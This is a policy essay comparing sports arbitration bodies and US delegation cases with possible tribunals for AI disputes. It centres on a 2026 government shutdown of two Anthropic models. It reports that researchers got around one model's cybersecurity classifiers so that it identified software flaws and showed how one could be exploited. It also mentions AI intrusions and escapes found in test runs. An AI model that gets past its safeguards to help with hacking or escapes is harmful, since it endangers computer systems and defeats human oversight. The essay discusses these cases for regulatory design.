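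Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls for a new corporate offence covering preventable harm by AI agents, which would add the threat of criminal penalties. He points to the Hugging Face attack and to three intrusions that Anthropic discovered only when it reviewed its own test runs. In the United States, a company convicted of a crime can lose its government contracts, so the offence would also carry a form of exclusion.

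Anthropic found those intrusions by looking for them and then told the public, but a company that expected to be prosecuted might not look. Sport deals with this problem by rewarding honesty. An athlete facing a four-year ban who admits the violation and accepts the penalty within 20 days has the ban cut by a year, and one who helps to catch others can have up to three-quarters of the ban suspended. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for an escape that the developer reported within days, and reserve the heaviest penalties for escapes that it hid.

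There is room for penalties like WADA's between a fine and a permanent bar. A developer that missed a reporting deadline could get a public notice and three months to fix its procedures. If it failed again, it could have to pay for an outside supervisor to work inside the company. A developer that concealed a dangerous incident could lose the right to release new models for six months, while its existing ones stayed available. That would spare the hospitals and small businesses that depend on them, which are in a similar position to the clean Russian athletes. The suspension would still hurt the developer, because rivals release a new model every month or two, and a tribunal might be willing to order it.

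## Review by the courts

A developer barred from releasing new models for six months would probably go to court within days. An athlete who loses at CAS can go to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, because CAS has its legal seat in Lausanne, but the Swiss judges examine very little of the case. In 2025 two European courts ruled that people who had no choice about going to CAS were entitled to a fuller review. American judges disagree about how closely a government agency must supervise a private body that punishes people.

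### What the Swiss judges look at

Swiss law lets a party challenge an international arbitration award on five grounds: the panel was put together improperly; it wrongly accepted or refused the case; it ruled on something nobody had asked for or ignored something a party did ask for; it failed to treat the sides equally or to hear them both; or the result offends public policy, meaning the basic principles that Swiss judges think any legal system should respect. An athlete cannot challenge an award merely because the panel misread the rules or believed the wrong expert.

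Few challenges succeed. Swiss arbitration lawyers usually put the success rate at around 7%, counting commercial awards as well as sporting ones. Sportlegis' *International Sports-Related Disputes in 2025 and What to Expect in 2026* (2025) mentions numerous complaints in 2025 that a panel had not properly heard a party, all of which the judges dismissed. Challenges on public policy grounds are even harder to win, because the outcome itself must violate public policy, and bad reasoning is not enough. The best-known success is from 2012, when the judges annulled an award that would have let FIFA bar the Brazilian midfielder Matuzalem from football indefinitely until he paid a former club nearly €12 million.

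A party can also ask for revision, which reopens an award because of evidence found later. The American gymnast Jordan Chiles got another chance at her bronze medal from the Paris Olympics this way. CAS had found that her coach queried her score four seconds too late, but her side then produced video suggesting otherwise. Mondaq reports that the judges annulled the award over the new evidence but on the same day refused a separate application to set it aside. *Federal Supreme Court Annuls CAS Award in Jordan Chiles Case* calls the decision rare and explains that the CAS panel must now consider the evidence but may otherwise decide the facts and the law afresh, so Chiles could still lose. Kamila Valieva also asked for revision, saying that RUSADA and WADA had withheld an expert report, but the judges found no fraud and turned her down.

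Narrow review benefits athletes as well as federations. An athlete who wins at CAS can usually compete straight away, whereas under broader review a richer federation could prolong the case until the athlete retired. Rivals also need to know who won the medal. Because one tribunal hears nearly all disputes, the rules mean roughly the same thing in every country. Bantekas points out in *Sport Arbitration and Human Rights* that most countries limit challenges to arbitration awards in a similar way, and warns that CAS might move elsewhere if the Swiss judges became much stricter. The risk of a move is a less attractive reason for restraint, since it would let the tribunal choose its own supervisor.

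### Caster Semenya

Caster Semenya of South Africa won Olympic gold medals in the 800 metres in 2012 and 2016. She has been legally female since birth and was born with a condition that raises her testosterone above the typical female range. In 2018 the athletics federation adopted rules under which women with such conditions had to keep their testosterone below 5 nanomoles per litre of blood for six months before entering certain international races. Semenya had taken medication under an earlier version of the rules and reported significant side effects. She refused to take it again, and the federation barred her from those races.

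CAS ruled against Semenya in 2019. The panel accepted that the rules discriminated, but found this necessary and proportionate to keep competition among women fair. *The ECtHR's Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland* recounts the panel's serious doubts. Athletes might not be able to stay under the testosterone limit because their levels fluctuate naturally, and the panel was uneasy about the federation's choice of races. It relied on the federation to adjust the rules over time.

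The Swiss judges rejected her appeal in August 2020. They took CAS's findings of fact as given, questioned whether discrimination by a private body could breach public policy at all, and found the panel's conclusions reasonable. Swiss law did not allow them to examine the award freely, according to *DSD regulations*, a summary of the ruling.

Semenya then took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. In 2023 seven judges ruled for her by four votes to three, finding that Switzerland had failed to protect her from discrimination. The Swiss government had the case referred to the court's larger Grand Chamber, which overturned most of that ruling on 10 July 2025. The Grand Chamber held that Semenya had acquired a right to a fair hearing from the Swiss judges by appealing to them, but that Switzerland had no duty to protect a South African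 runner from the rules themselves, which a federation in Monaco had written. Four judges dissented on the second point.

She won her fair-hearing claim. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) held that her case had called for a "particularly rigorous examination" because the federation, which was far more powerful than she was, had imposed CAS on her as her only forum, and because the dispute concerned rights that Swiss law treats as fundamental. The Swiss judges had read public policy too narrowly to examine her complaint that closely.

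The judgment leaves the Swiss judges to work out what "particularly rigorous" means. Sportlegis expects something like a proportionality test, which asks whether a rule restricts a person more than its purpose requires. The Grand Chamber didn't decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful or examine CAS's independence. The judgment came too late for Semenya. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya's Judicial Marathon* notes that six years and two Olympics had gone by since she became ineligible, and the deadline for reopening the CAS award had also passed.

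So far the Swiss judges have read the ruling narrowly. On 11 December 2025 they decided the case of a Norwegian footballer who had walked out on a Russian club during the war in Ukraine. CAS had ordered him and his new Saudi club to pay more than €3 million, and he cited Semenya to argue that he had never freely accepted CAS. According to Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026), the judges held that he had raised this too late, and that the reasoning about forced arbitration does not cover ordinary contract disputes between players and clubs anyway. The distinction seems fair, because a player and a club can agree to take an employment dispute elsewhere, and Semenya could not. A case more like hers will be a better test, and one is likely because World Athletics has required a one-time gene test for anyone entering women's events since September 2025.

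### RFC Seraing

RFC Seraing, a small Belgian football club, sold an investment fund a share of the money it would earn from transferring some of its players. FIFA banned such deals, known as third-party ownership, in 2015, and punished the club with a fine and a temporary ban on signing players. CAS partly upheld the punishment after analysing at length whether FIFA's ban was compatible with EU law, and the Swiss judges confirmed the award. Seraing had also sued in Belgium, where the courts had to decide whether the award had already settled the matter. Belgium's highest court referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

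On 1 August 2025 the EU judges answered that it had not. Professional clubs must accept CAS to play, and Swiss judges cannot ask the EU court how to interpret EU law because Switzerland is outside the EU. The EU judges had objected to this gap in December 2023, in a case about skaters whom the International Skating Union had threatened with bans for entering rival events. Homburger's *ECtHR in Semenya v. Switzerland* treats that ruling and Semenya's as part of the same trend towards closer scrutiny of compulsory arbitration.

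Under the Seraing ruling, when a federation makes arbitration a condition of doing business in the EU, national courts must be able to check the award against the core of EU law. That core is competition law and the freedoms to work, trade and move money across borders. The courts must be able to suspend a sanction while they decide, and must disregard any national rule that would treat the award as final. They may correct how CAS interpreted and applied this law but cannot reopen the facts.

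That last limit may hurt the club, because CAS made several findings of fact about third-party ownership that will bind the Belgian judges. Seraing could get its review and still lose. The EU judges' own adviser had also proposed review against every right in EU law, but the judges allowed a narrower one.

How far the ruling applies within national sport is less settled. In December 2025 another adviser to the EU court, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, gave his opinion on Italian rules that prevent ordinary judges from annulling sporting sanctions. He thought that courts must normally have this power, but that Italy might not need to grant it if its sports tribunals are independent enough to count as courts themselves.

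Federations have started to adapt before every legal question is settled. According to Sportlegis, they are moving towards milder sanctions, and are writing proportionality tests into their rules because they expect judges to apply such tests. UEFA, which runs European football, had already changed its rules on rival competitions in 2024 so that CAS cases about them could have their legal seat in Dublin. Irish courts, unlike Swiss ones, can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

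### One court or many

Both rulings rest on the same argument. Companies that choose arbitration give up access to the courts for something they want more, usually speed or privacy, and they lose that benefit if a judge re-examines the arbitrators' decision. An athlete who must accept CAS in order to work has not made that choice. So the less freedom a party had to refuse arbitration, the more closely a public court should review the result. The Munich judges who ruled for Claudia Pechstein in 2015 had reasoned similarly.

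But if many courts review the same award, they may disagree. Suppose each national court had a 5% chance of rejecting a given award. If courts in ten countries reviewed it, the chance that at least one rejected it would be about 40%. An athlete could then be banned in Italy but free to race in Belgium. Such conflicts should be rare, since most disputes would reach only one or two courts, and all EU courts can refer questions to the same EU judges. Sportlegis expects the practical reach to be limited but sees a real risk of delay.

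The disagreements would come from the number of courts, however, not from how closely each one reviews a case. The Semenya ruling requires closer review by a single court, so it creates no contradictions. The Seraing ruling had to rely on courts in up to 27 countries because EU judges can't give orders to a Swiss court. A new tribunal could avoid this problem by placing its legal seat in the market it controls. An AI tribunal that could shut a model out of both Europe and the United States would need a reviewing court in each.

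### The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority

American judges start with a different question: whether Congress may give public power to a private body at all. The leading case concerns thoroughbred racing. In 2020 Congress passed an anti-doping law that put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules. Four of the Authority's nine governors come from the racing industry. The Authority hoped to hire USADA, but they did not reach an agreement, and another private company now tests the horses and brings the charges.

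A trainer is strictly liable for what the tests find. Someone who contests a charge goes to an arbitrator, and can then appeal to a judge at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), possibly to the commissioners, and finally to a federal court. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the Authority and its testing unit agree between them on the arbitrator, which leaves the accused worse off than an athlete at CAS. Suspensions usually stay in force during the appeal.

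Racing groups and several states sued under the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help run a government programme only if it works under a public agency that has the final say. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's power to write rules because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's view. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, in wording borrowed from the law that governs FINRA. The appeals courts have accepted the rule-making ever since.

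Courts still disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit objected in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so". The judges thought reviewing a penalty afterwards was too late. They also contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors.

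The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had unanimously upheld the same law in December 2025. The court reasoned that the FTC keeps control because it can rewrite the enforcement procedures and reconsider every penalty from scratch. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton as saying the Authority "lacks the final say".

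The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends the law with the example of a jockey whom the Authority penalises for striking a horse too often. It argues that an FTC judge could check the decision by "rewatching the same video", so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. This argument works well for a penalty that the FTC can suspend and then cancel, but badly for a search, which nobody can undo. The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on searches and subpoenas.

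In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to hear the Sixth Circuit case, and in August the government and the Authority asked it to hear the Fifth Circuit case. At the end of August, the Court had not said whether it would take either. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, and FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Authority was still working in most racing states, though not in Louisiana or West Virginia.

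### Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has made the same argument against FINRA. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel barred the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to pay customers more than $2.3 million and stop the misconduct. While Alpine was appealing inside FINRA, FINRA found that the firm had broken the order to stop more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began a fast-track process to expel Alpine. Alpine had already sued, claiming that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional.

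In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow win, ruling that FINRA could not expel the firm through its fast-track process until the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the judges singled out expulsion because a firm that loses its membership has to close its trading business, and a later SEC ruling cannot bring the business back. FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

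Alpine wanted the Supreme Court to go further, but the Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reads the denial as leaving room for future challenges. The rest of the lawsuit went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed it in 2026. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough.

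FINRA's fines may be more open to legal challenge than its other powers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. On 16 June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled that FINRA could discipline a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but the judges also raised the question of whether such cases require a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

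| Who reviews whom | Can it reconsider the facts? | Can it reconsider the law? | When does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Federal Tribunal, ordinary CAS award | No, apart from newly found evidence | Only public policy | After the award |
| Swiss Federal Tribunal, compulsory case about fundamental rights | Unsettled | More closely, to an unsettled depth | After the award |
| National courts in the EU | No | Yes, for the core of EU law | After the award, with power to suspend it |
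| FTC over the horseracing Authority | Yes, with new evidence | Yes | After the penalty, with power to suspend it |
| SEC over FINRA | Yes | Yes | Before a fast-track expulsion, after most other penalties |

### A private body that could block a model

No American court has ruled on a private body that can keep an AI model off the market, but the horseracing and Alpine cases suggest what such a body would need to survive a court challenge. A federal agency would have to be able to rewrite the body's rules. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, the safest course would be to assume that the Fifth Circuit is right and have an agency official approve each subpoena and each order to hold back a model. The private body would still do most of the work, but the agency would take responsibility for it. An official with a small staff could approve a subpoena in a day or two.

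The timing of review is harder to settle. If the body expelled a developer, the Alpine ruling would almost certainly require the agency to review the decision before it took effect. A six-month suspension falls between expulsion and a fine, because the developer would survive but might lose a lead over its rivals that no later ruling could restore. A cautious Congress would treat any long suspension as an expulsion, requiring the same prior review and restricting the model's release in the meantime. Frazier, who wants to separate the functions of an AI regulator, suggests that the law should set these deadlines in advance and name a single federal court to hear appeals.

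The agency must also be able to do the review. The government's argument about the jockey depends on someone at the FTC being able to watch a video, which takes minutes and no training. Repeating a test of whether a model can break into a protected network could take weeks and would need specialists. An agency without them would have to accept the private body's findings, and a developer could fairly argue that the agency did not really have the final say. The agency would therefore need its own technical staff and access to a stored copy of the model that the body had tested.

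The body should probably rely on withholding approval and leave money penalties to the attorney general and the ordinary courts, because fines it imposed itself could be challenged for denying the right to a jury trial.

The nondelegation cases lead Congress to give power to an agency rather than a private body, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in the Slaughter case the president can dismiss the people who run most agencies. If Congress follows the nondelegation cases more carefully, the president therefore gains more direct control over which models reach the market. A state body or a tribunal set up by contract would avoid both the federal limits on delegation and the president's control, though state constitutions have limits of their own. But if developers had to join a contractual tribunal to sell models, the European argument about compulsion would apply, and a developer shut out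 of the EU could probably ask a national court there to check the decision against competition law.

### What a judge can check

A court could review a good deal without knowing anything about AI. The Swiss judges in the Chiles case had to decide whether the new evidence about the inquiry might have changed the result, and could do that without assessing a gymnast's routine. In April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky struck down the formula the horseracing Authority had used to charge racetracks for its costs, after Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, received a bill of roughly $2 million. The judge found the formula arbitrary without needing an opinion on doping. An AI body that charged developers a levy should expect the same kind of challenge.

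Semenya's case shows how a court can review a scientific dispute without trying to settle it. The Swiss judges could not have measured the effect of testosterone on running. But CAS had said in its award that it doubted whether athletes could stay under the testosterone limit, and it upheld the rules anyway. A judge can ask whether a tribunal addressed the doubts it raised itself. If an AI panel wrote that a test might overstate a model's abilities, then blocked the model based on that test alone, a judge could send the case back without knowing how the test worked.

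Other questions are closer to what judges do every day:

- whether the body had published the standard before it tested the model
- whether anyone on the panel owned shares in the developer or a rival
- whether the developer saw the evidence in time to answer it
- whether a second team had repeated the finding, if the rules required it
- whether the panel considered a milder order, such as release to a limited group of customers

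Judges should not decide whether the model is dangerous or what score counts as failing a test, because that would replace the judgment of people chosen for their knowledge with that of one person without their expertise. If a judge finds a serious mistake, they should normally return the case to the panel with a short deadline, much as the Swiss judges did in the Chiles case. The interim restrictions on the model could stay in place until the panel decides again, unless the mistake was the only reason for them.

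## A blocked AI release as a test case

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market within hours, and their developer, Anthropic, had no neutral body to complain to. The dispute ended 18 days later in a private negotiation. It raised many of the problems that sports tribunals have faced, such as who should prosecute and how long a temporary ban should last, so it is a good test of whether their solutions would work for AI.

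### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

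Commerce acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is among Anthropic's biggest investors (Masnick, 2026, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*).

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how each side saw the bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later ran the same test on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could reproduce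 the demonstration.

Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company was not neutral. The best support for its account comes from the other side. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, but Fable 5 stayed blocked (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more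 often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for the government's own tests.

### Where Anthropic could appeal

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers grew concerned about the government's willingness to intervene.

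The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela but applied it to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives answers, not the model, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that rivals abroad can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions, which Anthropic itself has warned about. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible but notes that in January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

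Anthropic had no quick remedy. It could apply for a licence, but Commerce would decide the application. Commerce's regulations generally let a company ask an under secretary in the same department to reconsider a decision, but the decision normally stays in force in the meantime. The only option outside the department was a court. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the order would survive a court challenge, partly because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

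A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, instead sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter, so people guessed at its motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company insisted on keeping limits on military use of its models. Anthropic was still fighting that label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Commerce may have acted only on Amazon's evidence, but outsiders could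 not tell, just as they could not tell why FIFA had replaced its ethics chairs.

### Who would file and who would judge

Suppose Congress had already created an AI tribunal modeled on CAS, with a separate unit to investigate and prosecute. Amazon's researchers could have sent their report to that unit, which would have tested the bypass itself and asked Anthropic for a reply before bringing any charge. The Athletics Integrity Unit is the best model for such a unit, and an AI equivalent would have had no part in the Pentagon quarrel. Commerce should also have been able to file a case itself if the unit seemed too lenient, as WADA and World Athletics both did against Erriyon Knighton.

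Sport's rules on who may appeal would have worked badly in this case. They shut out a doped athlete's rivals, and they would have shut out Legion, which had lost a product it relied on through no fault of its own. A tribunal could accept short written statements and let one customer speak for the others, since it couldn't hear from hundreds of millions of users.

Letting the parties nominate judges, as CAS does, would also have been a poor choice. Commerce and the large developers would appear often enough to learn which judges suited them, as federations seem to. Drawing three judges at random would keep them from picking those judges. The Commerce secretary should also have no say over whether a judge keeps the job, since FIFA's Council used a similar power in 2017.

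Neutral technical experts would be harder to find than neutral judges, because the big AI companies own parts of each other. Amazon, which wrote the report, has invested in Anthropic, as have Google and Microsoft. An expert from any of the three might want to protect the investment or damage a competitor.

### Who would pay

A compulsory levy on developers would be the safest source of money. The US government could have withheld dues from a tribunal that ruled for Anthropic, as it has from WADA. CAS's system, in which both sides pay fees, would have been adequate for Commerce and Anthropic, but Legion would have needed something like the CAS legal aid fund.

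The settlement created a different kind of dependence. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. More testing is useful, and nothing suggests that Commerce demanded this in return for lifting the order. But a regulator that can switch off a company's products should not accept resources from that company under a deal that no neutral party has reviewed. Sport offers little help here, since the Code lets WADA settle cases without a stated test, as it did with Jannik Sinner. An AI tribunal should have to approve each settlement and should strike out any terms unrelated to the alleged danger.

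### What Commerce would have to prove

Commerce would first have had to name the rule Anthropic had broken, and in June there wasn't one. Athletes can look up a steroid in a published list, whereas nobody had published how serious a bypass must be before a developer has to withdraw a model.

Strict liability would be the worst doping rule to borrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and that applying Commerce's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if any bypass counted as a violation, every developer would probably be guilty.

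Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. In its June outline, Anthropic did not say how to combine the scores, and adding them would be a mistake. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. An easy, well-known trick that gives an attacker nothing new might score 0, 1, 3 and 3, totaling 7. An obscure technique that gives experts powerful new abilities might score 3, 2, 1 and 0, totaling 6, and so rank as less serious. Multiplying the first score by the sum of the others ranks them correctly, with 0 for the trick and 9 for the technique. Developers should not have the last word on the formula, so an outside body would need to adopt it, much as WADA adopts the Code.

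With a rule like this, the evidence would have been fairly simple for an AI dispute. The panel would have needed to decide only whether the bypass let people do anything they could not already do with other models, not how dangerous Fable 5 was in general. A neutral team could have repeated Amazon's tasks on several models within days. If the others had matched Fable 5, Commerce would have had to drop the case or justify leaving the others alone. The panel could have reached that point without investigating what officials in Washington thought of Anthropic.

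Matching Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks would not have fully settled the dispute, though. A bypass that works on easy flaws may also work on hard ones that only the strongest model can exploit. The neutral team should also have tested the bypass on harder tasks, and Commerce would have deserved to win if it had worked on them.

Two other parts of doping procedure, early disclosure of the evidence and a sealed second sample, would have helped. Before USADA charged Knighton, he learned which substance the laboratory had found and had the second sample tested. Anthropic had to comply at once with a letter that gave no details, and by its account the government had offered only verbal evidence. A sealed sample also lets a later test examine the original material. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's safeguards within about two weeks, so a test in July would have examined a different product unless a custodian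 had kept a copy of the June version.

### What would hold in the meantime

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government's approach. If officials believed foreigners could gain hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

Doping cases often follow the same order. But a suspended athlete can get a quick hearing, as Kamila Valieva did, whereas Anthropic had no independent body to ask for one.

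Congress could have kept Commerce's power to act quickly and added a hearing. For example, it could have let Commerce suspend a model for seven days, with written reasons, after which the suspension would lapse unless the tribunal confirmed it. Either the suspension would have ended on 19 June, 11 days before the controls did, or Commerce would have had to show its evidence.

An emergency panel could have met by 14 June. It might have let Fable 5 return on condition that every cybersecurity request went to the older Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that the classifiers blocked. Vetted organisations could have kept access to Mythos 5. CAS's test for temporary relief would have suited this decision.

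If the full panel had then taken 30 days, it would have ruled on 14 July, two weeks after negotiation ended the real dispute. The two sides might well have settled anyway, but they would have known the emergency panel's view of the evidence while they bargained, and Anthropic would have had less need to offer concessions to get its products back.

### The ruling and the court

A panel that found the bypass serious could have used graded penalties like WADA's. It might have given Anthropic a deadline to fix the bypass, limited the model to vetted users if the company missed it, and suspended the model if the problem remained. WADA must also say what an organisation has to do to end a sanction, and a similar duty would have been particularly useful here. Soon after the order, Just Security wrote that Commerce could end speculation by explaining the threat and the steps that would remove it.

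Excluding people by nationality, as sports bodies have done with Russians, would have been the wrong approach. Commerce restricted users by citizenship, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. Rozenshtein also warned that barring foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A tribunal created only by a contract among developers could not have stopped Commerce from sending the letter, just as CAS has no authority over governments. Congress would have had to require Commerce to bring its case to the tribunal.

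Narrow review like that of the Swiss judges would not have been enough, because Anthropic could not have avoided this tribunal, just as Caster Semenya could not avoid CAS. A federal court should have decided the legal questions in full, including whether using a model counts as exporting it, but on technical questions it could have reviewed only the procedure. Commerce's actual order would have failed two of the simplest checks, because the department had published no standard beforehand and had given Anthropic no chance to answer the evidence.

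### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

CAS hears hundreds of cases a year. If five AI developers each had two disputes a year, an AI tribunal would hear ten, so it would not need a list of arbitrators as long as CAS's. With three judges on each case, ten judges would hear three cases a year each, which might be enough to learn the subject. But each appointment would matter far more than it does at CAS, so sport's lessons about long terms and outside appointment matter more here. Sport's lifetime bans probably do not carry over to so small an industry.

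A doped athlete mostly harms other athletes, who follow the same rules and can move up in the results if the doper is disqualified. In the Fable 5 dispute, the potential victims were outside the system: hospitals or power companies if Commerce was right, and customers like Legion if Anthropic was. WADA can appeal a ruling even when the prosecutor and the accused both accept it, as it did over the oxtail ruling. An AI tribunal needs a public advocate with the same right, because a settlement can suit a developer and a government while leaving other people at risk.

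**Secret evidence.** CAS arbitrators normally see the same evidence as both sides, but a government may have intelligence that it will not show a developer. In some security cases, Britain and Canada appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the person who cannot. This weakens the person's right to answer the evidence but does not remove it. The Fable 5 dispute probably didn't need this procedure. According to Masnick, Anthropic had a copy of Amazon's report and shared it with an outside security expert, so Commerce could have put its case in writing with little risk.

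The presumption in sports cases that testing laboratories are right does not transfer to AI evaluations, but having a second team repeat a test does. Publishing the standard in advance also transfers, because a tribunal could not apply criteria that it was not allowed to quote in its ruling. Washington has not yet published the standard for its August review framework, and Allen's organisation has asked a court for an urgent order to release the details.

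The risk of an irreversible attack justifies acting early, but only for a short time. Suppose a suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious attack would cost $5 billion. A two-day suspension costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the attack. An 18-day suspension costs $900 million, so the chance must be above 18%. Officials might reasonably guess at 2% on a Friday evening, but they would need evidence that someone else has checked to support a figure of 18%. Sport's test for temporary relief therefore still works here, as long as the process is much faster than it was for Valieva.

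**Governments with several roles.** In June the US government was both Anthropic's regulator and a customer that had fallen out with the company. It also competes with China, partly through the firms it regulates. Russia had a similar mixture of roles in sport. The lesson is again to have foreigners run the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so it could have repeated Amazon's work quickly. But it would partly have been checking its own earlier work, so Canada or Japan might have been a better choice. Washington might object to foreign help in a national security case.

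### Two published designs

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a small foundation that would judge whether AI companies have real controls over their own decisions. Each company would say publicly who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when the company builds faster than anyone can check. The foundation would accept an answer only if it gave a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone had used or tested, or an honest statement that nobody had. It would publish its judgement of each answer with the company's reply. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

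In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a much larger problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their treaty would ban the largest training runs, and Article XI covers accusations that a country has broken the rules.

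| | Independent body in *Who Can Say No?* | Article XI of the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a matter | Laboratories and others, by submitting answers | Any member state |
| Who decides | Five to seven named people, with no seat for a laboratory or fund under review | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, by consensus |
| Who pays | Laboratories and investors through a common fund, none giving more than 20% | The council's members, on a scale they set |
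| Deadlines | First judgements within eight weeks | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, five days to explain |
| Strongest measure | Publishing that an answer is inadequate | Calling for sanctions, requiring a state to give up AI hardware, or recommending direct action against it |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose much better rules on independence. Only the other members could remove someone from the body, which would protect members from the kind of decision FIFA's Council made in 2017. The body would also collect two years of committed funding before publishing any judgements, so a funder angry about an early ruling could not quickly cut off its money.

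The proposed independent body would not have resolved the Fable 5 dispute, because it would not examine models or rule on their safety. For that, the proposal calls for a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to stop a release, but only the independent body could extend a supervisor's emergency stop. Without technical access, the body would have to either trust the supervisor or become the kind of evaluator it is not meant to be.

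The paper also starts from the premise that outsiders can warn most laboratories but cannot stop them. That premise needs updating for this case, because Commerce stopped two models in an evening. The paper's questions should therefore go to governments as well as companies, and for a release they should include who can lift a ban.

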